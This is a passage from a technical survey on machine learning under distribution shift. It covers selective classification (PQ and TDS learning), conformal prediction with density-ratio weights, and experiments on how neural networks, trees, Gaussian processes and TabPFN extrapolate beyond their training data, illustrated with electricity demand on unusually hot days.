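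Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a model of this kind called PQ learning. The learner receives labelled training examples from P and unlabelled test inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a selector, which accepts or rejects each input. For a chosen ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

- the selector rejects at most a share ε of inputs from P, and
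- at most a share ε of inputs from Q are both accepted and misclassified.

This has to hold for every P and Q, as long as the true rule belongs to a known class and the labels have no noise.

The limit on errors is a share of all test inputs, so the error rate on accepted inputs can still be high if the selector accepts few of them. If ε is 1% and the selector accepts only 2% of the test days, half of its predictions on the accepted days could be wrong.

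The limit on rejections applies to P because Q may lie entirely where there are no data, which makes a fixed limit for Q impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the selector rejects at most a share of the test inputs equal to ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 1 when their supports are disjoint. If the density ratio of Q to P never exceeds B, the selector rejects at most a share Bε of the test inputs. For the record with 2% evenly spread hot days, B is 50, so with ε = 0.1% the selector rejects at most 5% of the hot days.

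A PQ learner decides what to reject by looking for inputs on which classifiers give different predictions despite agreeing on the training data. In the earlier example of flagging days when demand exceeds capacity, the true cut-off is 0.5. All classifiers that use a single cut-off and fit the record have that cut-off in the small gap between the hottest "no" day and the coolest "yes" day. The learner rejects test days in that gap and predicts on all others, even at 1.5.

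If the class instead contains intervals ("yes between a and b"), the upper end could be anywhere above 1. The rules that fit the training data then disagree about hotter days, so the learner has to decline to predict on those days. The same happens with single cut-offs if demand has never exceeded capacity.

A learner that rejects every point of disagreement may reject more inputs than it needs to. If the class contains intervals and every day on record is a "no", a short "yes" interval could fit between any two neighbouring temperatures on record, so the learner would reject every unrecorded temperature. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by using the unlabelled test inputs. Their learner rejects only gaps that contain more than k test inputs and predicts "no" elsewhere. The true interval must lie within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

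Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, look for one that disagrees with h on many test inputs that are still accepted, meaning more than a share ε of the whole test set.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

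The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. The algorithm therefore can't stop while h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, which implies that it will reject few new inputs from P.

With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the error and rejection rates are at most of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For a single cut-off, ten years of daily data and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits errors to about 30% and rejections to about 15%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is the best possible rate for some classes, whereas learning without a shift achieves d/n. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data with a shift, compared with twice as much without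 one.

The guarantee is weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one errs on a share η of inputs under both P and Q, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. With η = 1%, that is about 10%, ignoring constants.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser form of abstention, known as TDS learning. The learner receives the same data as a PQ learner but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. With probability at least 1 − δ,

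- if it accepts, its classifier has a test error of at most ε, and
- if P and Q are identical, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. The definition allows any Q, but most of the algorithms in the paper assume a particular form for P, such as a normal distribution.

Their main tool compares moments, which are averages of powers and products of the inputs, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂. The learner rejects if any moment of the test inputs, up to some degree, is far from the corresponding moment of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels, coded as +1 and −1, and predicts the polynomial's sign.

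Matching moments guarantee low test error because the squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to degree 2k. If these match, two polynomials that are close on average under P are also close under Q. The true rule is not a polynomial, so the proof bounds it below and above by two polynomials whose squared difference is small on average under P. The fitted polynomial is close to both under P, so it is close to both under Q, and therefore to the true rule.

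In the demand example, the learner rejects because temperature has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.33 on the training days, compared with 1.25 and 1.58 on the hot days. But disjoint supports don't always lead to rejection. In the earlier example, where training days have odd-numbered temperatures and test days have even-numbered ones, the low-degree moments are almost identical, so a test with some tolerance would accept. If the true rule is a single cut-off, accepting is correct, because any cut-off that fits the training days is wrong on at most one test temperature.

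Klivans and colleagues also treat the case in which one label is missing from the training data. They assume normally distributed training inputs and consider halfspaces, which label an input "yes" when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If both labels are reasonably common, the learner can locate the boundary precisely and check that few test inputs lie close to it. If every training label is "no", the boundary could be anywhere far from the centre. In that case, the learner uses moments to check that the test inputs don't spread much farther than the training inputs in any direction. If the check passes, predicting "no" everywhere remains accurate. With d features, the running time is d raised to a power of order log(1/ε), while matching moments alone would require a power of about 1/ε².

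Certifying a classifier can be much harder than learning it. For monotone rules on d features, in which switching a feature on never changes a "yes" to a "no", ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time, but any TDS learner needs 2^Ω(d) time. With 100 features, the exponents are about 10 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The two models are equivalent

A PQ learner gives more detailed information than a TDS learner. It is easily turned into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole test set whenever the selector rejects noticeably more than a share ε of the inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a TDS learner can also be turned into a PQ learner, for learners that work with every training distribution.

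The reduction first runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier is good enough for all test inputs, so the selector can accept everything. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between P and Q from a sample of m test inputs. If m training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the probability of acceptance falls by some fixed amount over the m replacements, so at least one replacement must cause a fall of order 1/m. This gives a test that tells a single training input from a single test input slightly better than chance.

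The reduction uses many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions, running the TDS learner again in each region. It stops dividing a region in one of three situations:

| Region | What the PQ learner does there |
|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Uses the TDS learner's classifier |
| Almost all inputs come from Q | Rejects |
| Almost all inputs come from P | Predicts anything, since few test inputs are affected |

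For example, suppose half of the test days are ordinary and half are hotter than any on record. A TDS learner may reject all of them. The reduction would predict on the ordinary days and reject the hot ones, unless the TDS learner could also certify its predictions for the hot days.

Standard boosting, which combines weak tests by reweighting the data, doesn't work here. If the TDS learner accepted a reweighted test set, its guarantee would apply to the reweighted distribution, not to Q. Dividing the space into regions avoids this problem because the guarantee holds within each region of Q. The number of calls to the TDS learner is polynomial in m and 1/ε.

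Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is computationally hard, so the equivalence implies that TDS learning of halfspaces is hard too, even though an ordinary learner can fit them to noiseless data in polynomial time. A TDS learner for halfspaces that works with every P and has error ε could be used to learn rules that combine about 1/ε halfspaces with "and". As of May 2026, it was a long-standing open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules, even with only two halfspaces. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, learning rules that combine polynomially many halfspaces takes close to exponential time.

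These results are limits on computing time, not on the amount of information in the data, so they matter for models with many features but matter little to a utility that uses one cut-off on one temperature variable.

The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can query the label of any input it chooses before it receives the test inputs. When the boundary passes through the origin, the learner queries the labels of random, normally distributed inputs, multiplies each input by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, so the learner can predict confidently on inputs that lie far enough from the boundary. It then rescales the remaining training inputs so that a reasonable share of them are also far from the boundary, and repeats the process until it has covered all but a share ε of the training data. The algorithm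 runs in polynomial time with no assumption about P or Q.

Part of this method's power comes from extra data, since it may request labels for inputs outside the training range. A person can label an unusual photograph on request, but the utility can't find out what demand would be at 45 °C without a simulator it trusts.

### Structured training data

Another way to avoid the hardness result is to assume more about the training distribution P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) constructs PQ learners for distributions under which low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their typical size. Normal distributions and independent yes-or-no features both qualify.

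Requiring moments to match is too strict for a learner that can reject individual inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], test inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the correct label is "yes" for inputs above 0. A selector that rejects little of the training distribution P has to accept almost all of [0, 1]. The accepted test inputs are then all labeled "yes", compared with half of the training inputs, so the average labels can't match.

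The new algorithm requires only that no non-negative low-degree polynomial has a much larger average on the accepted test inputs than on the training inputs. It checks this separately for inputs it classifies as "yes" and as "no". The condition resembles a bound on the density ratio, but it has to hold only for averages of these polynomials. If a polynomial violates it, the algorithm rejects inputs where that polynomial is large and checks again.

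This greatly reduces the running time for some classes. For example, the exponent falls from about √s to about log² s for rules that join s groups of conditions with "or", on evenly distributed yes-or-no features.

The method also allows for imperfect rules. Let η be the share of training inputs that the selector may reject. The error on accepted test inputs then includes a term equal to the sum of two training errors divided by η. One is the training error of the best classifier for P, and the other is that of the best classifier for P and Q together. If each is 0.1%, this term is 4% when η is 5% and 20% when η is 1%.

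### Neural networks and imperfect rules

The theory of TDS learning initially covered only classification. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended it to numerical outputs. If their learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on the test distribution is at most

opt + λ + ε,

where opt is again the lowest training error in the class and λ the lowest sum of training and test error.

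Networks generally require high-degree polynomials, which have too many moments to compare one by one, so the learner builds a smaller set of features from the training and test inputs. It then checks that the average products of these features are similar under P and Q.

When the training inputs are bounded and meet a condition like the one above, the running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. For a single ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the running time grows like 2^(c/ε), where c is an unspecified constant. If c is 1, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this factor from about 1,000 to about 10³⁰. The test inputs can have any distribution, but there is a mild limit on how extreme the test outputs can be.

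The theorem covers rules that a small network could express, but the learner fits a polynomial, so the theorem does not bound the error of a network trained in the usual way.

When no rule in the class is perfect, accepting a test set doesn't certify any particular error rate, because λ is unknown without test labels. The guarantee can still be tighter or looser in its other terms. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes opt from the bound for classification. The paper defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h as the largest value, over all classifiers f in the class, of

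(how often h and f disagree on test inputs) − (training error of f).

This requires no test labels. Let f\* be the classifier that achieves λ, so that its training and test errors add up to λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f\* plus the rate at which h and f\* disagree on test inputs. That rate is at most the training error of f\* plus the shift multiaccuracy error of h. The test error of h is therefore at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error of h.

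If the best training error is 5% and λ is 12%, the guarantee improves from 17% + ε to 12% + ε. The learner may have to randomise its predictions to achieve this. For halfspaces with normally distributed training inputs, known methods run in time d raised to a power of about 1/ε². Stavropoulos proves that algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, including gradient descent and many other common methods, need a power of at least order 1/ε.

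### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses the uncertainty of a numerical forecast as an interval. Suppose the utility fits a model to part of its record and measures the model's absolute error on 99 other days, called calibration days. It then uses the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin on either side of each forecast. Without a shift, a new day's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval contains the true demand with at least 90% probability, whatever the model and the true rule.

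The 90% coverage is an average over all days, so it could be 90.5% on ordinary days and 0% on the hottest 0.5%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, when the inputs are continuous, guaranteeing coverage separately at almost every input, for every possible distribution, would require intervals of infinite average length.

Tibshirani and colleagues adapt the method to covariate shift by weighting each calibration error by the density ratio w at that day's input. The new day has weight w(x), but its error is unknown and could be any size, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. If the analyst knows w and it is always finite, coverage on test inputs is again at least 90%.

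The interval is infinite whenever the new day's share of the total weight,

w(x) / (w(x) + sum of the calibration weights),

exceeds 10%. In other words, the calibration weights have to add up to at least nine times w(x). In the record with evenly spread hot days, all hot days have equal weight and ordinary days have none, so the utility needs at least nine hot calibration days. If it sets aside half of its ten-year record for calibration, it has about 36. That is enough for 90% coverage but not for 99%, which takes 99 hot days.

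If the hot days thin out steadily towards 1.5, the average sum of the calibration weights is still 1,825, the number of calibration days. An interval is then infinite when w(x) exceeds about 200, which happens above about 1.44, or 44 °C. The method therefore gives no usable interval for the hottest eighth of the test days. When there are no hot days on record, every calibration weight is zero and every interval is infinite. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) analyses a related method that gives more weight to nearby inputs, and it explicitly sets the margin to infinity when the total weight is zero.

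In a test with an artificial shift on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, unweighted intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of outcomes and weighted ones covered 90.8%. Those weights came from the true ratio, but estimated weights did about as well. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage generally requires knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well.

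Estimated weights can hide a lack of overlap here too. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio with a classifier that separates training inputs from test inputs. When they used a random forest, they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. If the supports are disjoint and the classifier separates them perfectly, these limits give each hot day a weight of 99 and each ordinary day a weight of 1/99. The interval for a hot day would then become finite with about 88,000 calibration readings, or ten years of hourly data, even though none of the readings comes from a hot day.

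### Clipping the weights

Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, limit the weights in a way that accounts for what is lost. They estimate the ratio by the least-squares method described earlier, but search only among functions capped at a chosen value B. This makes the estimate more stable, at the price of ignoring part of the test distribution. The ignored share is

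1 − average of min(w, B) over training inputs,

which they can estimate without test labels. They then raise the coverage target to compensate.

In the record that thins out steadily, the ignored share is 12.5/B. With B = 500 it is 2.5%, so a target of 92.5% is enough for 90% coverage, apart from sampling error. With B = 125 it is 10%, so the target would have to be 100%. Increasing B reduces the ignored share but requires more data. Wang and Goel's bound on the number of training inputs needed to estimate the ratio contains a term that grows like B⁴, so doubling B can require 16 times as many inputs.

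The guarantee assumes overlap, but the formula is still useful without it. If the record stops at 1.45, at least a tenth of the test distribution is missing however large B is, so 90% coverage again needs a target of 100%. If the record has no hot days, the ignored share is 100%.

Wang and Goel note that a method can achieve any coverage target by returning every possible value, so they also prove an upper limit on how far their method's coverage exceeds the target.

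### When abstaining is useful

When the test tail is disjoint from the training inputs, all of these guarantees can hold without giving the utility any useful prediction of demand at 45 °C. A PQ learner can reject every temperature above 1, and then it rejects nothing from P and makes no errors on Q. A TDS learner can reject any set of hot days, because it only has to accept when P and Q are identical. Weighted conformal prediction returns infinite intervals.

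Some algorithms also reject inputs whose labels the training data could determine. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of Rejectron that ignores the training labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. Classifiers with cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 are such a pair, so this version rejects the hot days even when the labels show that the true cut-off is near 0.5.

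Abstaining helps when there is a good alternative to the model's prediction. Suppose the utility can keep reserve plants running on a rejected day for €1 million, and an unforeseen shortage would cost €50 million. The reserve is worth its cost if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a shortage. If only a few hot days a year are rejected, the utility might well pay for the reserve without knowing the exact probability.

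Rejections can also be useful after predictions have been made. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that has to classify lung scans immediately. Running the selector later on a batch of scans might have revealed a cluster of unusual scans caused by COVID-19, which was absent from scans taken before 2019.

Declining to predict does the most harm when the rare cases are the reason for building the model. A selector that rejects only the hottest 0.5% of days cannot help a utility decide how much capacity to build for a heatwave. The utility still has to choose a capacity, so an engineer or a simpler model has to extrapolate instead. Neighbouring utilities may also face rejections on the same days, because a heatwave can push temperatures across a whole region beyond the range on record. Reserves that could cover one utility on such a day may not cover all of its neighbours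 as well.

A selector may also reject some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. A selector might reduce these errors by rejecting many of the people underrepresented in the training data. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

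## Experiments on what trained models output outside their data

Ordinary forecasting software returns a demand forecast for 45 °C even if the utility has assumed nothing about demand at that temperature. The theorems limit how wrong that forecast can be. Experiments with trained models show what forecast to expect, which depends largely on the type of model.

### Straight lines from neural networks

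In a network with one input, temperature, and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit contributes zero on one side of some temperature and a straight line on the other. Their sum is made up of connected straight segments, with at most one bend per unit, and stays straight beyond the last bend.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks with twelve ReLU units to x² on [−3, 3]. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside that range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly improved the placement of the bends. Outside the range, a ReLU network extends its last segment in a straight line. If that segment matches the parabola's slope of 6 at x = 3, it reaches 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36.

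Counting bends shows that the output eventually becomes straight, but not how quickly. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved the rate for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent in tiny steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, coming within ε of it at a distance of order 1/ε. In ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output became nearly straight almost immediately, and a straight line explained more than 99% of the variance in predictions outside the training range. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, later found an exception within the same theory, where extrapolation is quadratic for test inputs close to the origin.

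In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks extrapolated linear rules well under many training settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin. They failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

Even when the true rule is linear, how well a network extrapolates depends on its training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide ReLU network converges to the true rule everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when some features took only negative values or when one feature never changed. Linear regression can still learn the rule in the first case, but a ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction, so it needs training data in all of them.

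Networks with other types of unit are expected to extrapolate differently. Sigmoid units level off on both sides, and Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network for x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although its training outputs went no higher than 9. GELU units, which are common in language models, are flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. The outputs of 14 of 15 trained GELU networks still kept growing on both sides, because units facing opposite ways dominate the two sides. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the true rule. For example, two-layer networks of quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

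### Trees and Gaussian processes

A regression tree divides the inputs into cells and predicts a constant in each, usually the average of the training outputs in that cell. If the input is temperature and the last split is below 37 °C, days at 37 °C and 45 °C fall into the same cell as the hottest training days and get the same forecast. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so their predictions also stop changing above the highest split. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026), tree-based models did noticeably worse than linear ones outside the training range.

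Freezing amounts to forecasting f\*(1) for every hotter day. This has the smallest possible worst-case error if the utility knows only a limit on the slope, but it ignores any trend. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes a tree that gradually replaces the constant with a Gaussian process forecast as an input moves away from the training data in its cell.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which gives demand at each temperature a mean and a variance before any data arrive. A kernel sets how strongly demand at two temperatures is correlated. With the common RBF kernel, the correlation at a distance r is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where the length-scale ℓ is usually fitted to the data. The correlation between the hottest recorded day and a temperature of 1.5 is 0.88 if ℓ = 1 and 0.14 if ℓ = 0.25. Where the correlation with every training day is close to zero,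 the forecast and its variance return to the prior mean and variance. If the analyst standardises the outputs first, the prior mean is the average training output.

Suppose demand follows x² on the record and each model fits the record almost perfectly. The models then give these forecasts at 1.5:

| Default | Forecast at 1.5 | Error if demand keeps following x² | Error if demand levels off at 1 |
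|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the last slope (ReLU network) | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Keep the last value (trees) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Return to the average (Gaussian process with a short length-scale) | 0.33 | 1.92 | 0.67 |

### Networks that drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of image and text networks tend to approach a constant as test inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the single prediction that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, that is the average target value in the training data. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class, so with ten equally common classes the predicted probabilities drift towards 10% each.

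Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions, and product reviews. They tested the networks on blurred and noisy images, sketches, skin images from other countries and reviews by other users. They measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and averaging the probability it gave to the correct answer on test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For three loss functions, as the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data.

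The distance is informative only if the mix of correct answers stays about the same. For the reviews, Kang and colleagues also kept only test items the model had misclassified, which may exaggerate the drift because models are often less confident when they are wrong.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. The first part of the proposed cause is that, after training, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which training examples vary. The features of an unfamiliar image match those directions less well, so the products are smaller, and they shrink further at each layer until the biases dominate. The second part is that the biases alone produce an output close to the best constant. Kang and colleagues observed both effects in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, and proved parts of the account for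 simplified networks.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces also moved an age-estimating network's predictions away from the constant, and the predicted ages rose as the noise increased. They suggest that the network may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

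Where the drift occurs, it can make a model abstain. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward is −3.5 for always choosing the same label and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict rewards drifts towards these averages on unfamiliar images, so it tends to abstain. In the experiments, such networks abstained more often as the shift grew and earned more points than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained.

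### Why some networks keep growing and others level off

The two findings concern different kinds of shift away from the training data. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, which make the signals inside the network grow. Noise or a change of style alters an image's pattern without making its pixel values much larger, so the signals can shrink if the new pattern matches the network's weights poorly.

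A network's outputs outside its training data also depend on its design. Rocha and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit, and that normalisation layers limit the size of the signals inside a network. They therefore expect unlimited growth mainly in regression networks without normalisation. However, normalisation can't fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks without it.

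*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) compares very wide networks, trained until they converge, with and without layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals separately for each input. Without it, the average output over random starting weights grows without limit for some training sets, but a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set. In tests on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

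A bounded prediction can still be badly wrong, for example when the network's outputs level off but the true rule is a straight line. The proven bound also grows with the number of training examples, and the result depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs elsewhere.

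### Models pretrained on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a network for tabular data that its developers pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. It takes a training set and test inputs together and predicts the test outputs without further training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) finds that its predictions stay within or close to the range of the training outputs. The paper attributes this to the pretraining, in which the developers split each synthetic dataset at random, so the outputs to be predicted usually lay inside the range of the known ones.

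In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained models on a sine wave between −π and π and tested them from π to 3π. The average error was 156% of the average size of the true values for an ordinary network and 226% for TabPFN. When the models received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the errors fell to 0.3% and 0.1%. These inputs repeat every 2π, so the test points no longer lay outside the training range.

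A transformation helps less if it leaves the test inputs outside the training range. In another experiment, models were trained on the rule x² with inputs from 1 to 2 and tested on inputs up to 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of input and output had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN's error on the same logarithms was 85%, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs.

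*TabularMath* (2026) shows that models can fail outside their training range even when the data contain enough information to work out the answers. It turns 114 mathematical problems into tables whose answers follow exactly from the inputs, with nearly all test answers outside the training range. Given 128 rows, TabPFN v2.5 was the only tabular method that did better than a constant forecast on the median problem, but it got only 7.8% of the answers exactly right. A formula search that used only the numbers solved 72 of the 100 problem types based on school mathematics.

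Different pretraining data might give a better default, but it did not in one test. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of TabPFN pretrained on synthetic data that changes over time. On the paper's 14 datasets, every harmful shift remained harmful, and the new version did measurably worse on three of them.

### Prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets

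Lawal and colleagues tested whether methods that report their own uncertainty give a warning when a default fails. They compared 12 methods for producing 95% prediction intervals, in three steps of increasing difficulty. The first is a random split. In the second, training and test data overlap, but high values of one variable are more common in the test data. On most of the datasets, the density ratio rises about 4.5-fold for each standard deviation of that variable. The third is a hard shift:

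| What the model predicts | Training data | Test data | Growth in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer | 3.6 times |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Water resistance of yachts | Scaled speed up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70 times |
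| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | Two types of fault | 1.4 times |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before December | From December | 2 times |

The first five have no overlap in the variable that shifts. In the last two the inputs mostly overlap, but the rule changes. The growth in error compares the hard shift with the random split and is the median over the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. Those methods had the following average coverage:

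| Method | Built on | Random split | Overlapping shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift, as a share of the output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution from boosted trees | Trees | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile network | Network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Quantiles from boosted trees | Trees | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Split conformal | Trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
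| Bayesian network | Network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Quantile forest | Trees | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Conformalised quantiles | Trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | Networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Network with random dropout | Network | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

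On the random split, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%. Coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets without overlap and 81% on the other two.

Each method's default behaviour outside its training data explains much of this. At 40% glazing, where the observed average heating load was 25.4 kWh/m², two of the tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The ensemble of networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while the Gaussian process moved back towards its average and predicted 21.9. The tree-based methods' prediction intervals contained 2% to 4% of the observed values on this dataset and none on the yacht dataset. Conformal calibration could not correct these intervals because it sets their margin using data on which the trees were accurate.

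Across all seven datasets, though, the tree-based methods had smaller typical errors under hard shift than the networks, at 18% to 19% of the output range compared with 23% to 39%. Keeping predictions constant was often wrong, but continuing a trend that no longer held could produce much larger errors. The trees' intervals failed because they did not widen as the error grew.

The Gaussian processes achieved their higher coverage with much wider intervals. On the ship's turbine, one with an RBF kernel covered every outcome with intervals twice as wide as the entire output range. The ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but they did not widen enough. No method was consistently best, although seven datasets are too few to rule out moderate differences.

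The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, abstained on 85% of test points under hard shift, and on 98% across the five datasets without overlap. On the concrete data it answered for only about eight points per run, and its intervals covered 67% of them. On the two datasets where the rule changed, it covered 95% to 97% of the answered points, but its theory doesn't guarantee coverage there.

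It also abstained on points in some datasets with overlap, including 54% of those for heating load and 76% for yachts, where the effective sample sizes were only 12 and 7. Better estimates of the density ratio would not have helped. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio, the method abstained on 28% of points using that ratio and 26% using estimates.

### Choosing settings with data from inside the range

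Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings using only training data, as a utility would have to. They scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for missed outcomes. Improvements on the training data correlated with improvements on the test data at 0.33 for the random split, 0.40 under overlapping shift, and only 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned settings beat the defaults 49% of the time.

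That average combines large effects in both directions. Tuning usually replaced the Gaussian process's RBF kernel with a rougher one. For the conformal version, this raised coverage on the heating data from 25% to 72% and lowered it on the ship's turbine data from 100% to 54%.

A theorem by Aguilar and colleagues shows why data from inside the range are such a poor guide. Suppose two rules differ on the training inputs by a root-mean-square gap of ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Under at least one of the rules, any procedure for telling them apart from n training examples is right with probability at most

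Φ(√n · ε/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This covers cross-validation and every other way of choosing a model from those data. For the earlier pair of rules, x² and x² + 0.002·T₁₀(x), with ten years of data and a noise level of 0.1, the limit is about 67%, not much better than a coin toss.

A few observations just outside the range help far more. By the same calculation, 30 readings spread evenly over (1, 1.1], less than 2 °C above the record, would be enough to identify the right rule 85% of the time.

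### Passing a test by luck

In experiments like these, researchers choose which inputs count as rare. Lawal and colleagues used one shift variable and one threshold for each dataset, and four of the seven datasets came from simulators or a towing tank. The results also depend heavily on the dataset. A researcher who tested only on the power plant data, where errors grew 1.4-fold, might conclude that extrapolation is fairly safe, while one who tested only on the yacht data might conclude that it is hopeless.

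A model can also predict well outside its data because its default prediction happens to match the true function. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a pretrained model for time series, on the same sine wave. Its error beyond the data was 8.9%, far lower than TabPFN's. They then gave it data from a polynomial that is almost identical to the sine wave between −π and π but diverges quickly from it outside that range. TimesFM again continued with a sine wave, and its error was 99.8%.

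A network's output outside its training range sometimes matches the true rule for reasons other than luck. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing zero extrapolates with almost no error, because the rule consists of two straight lines and the training data include part of each. A ReLU network can also represent a fifty-tooth sawtooth, but one trained on only three teeth would not continue the pattern, because accurate extrapolation requires data that include every bend in the rule.

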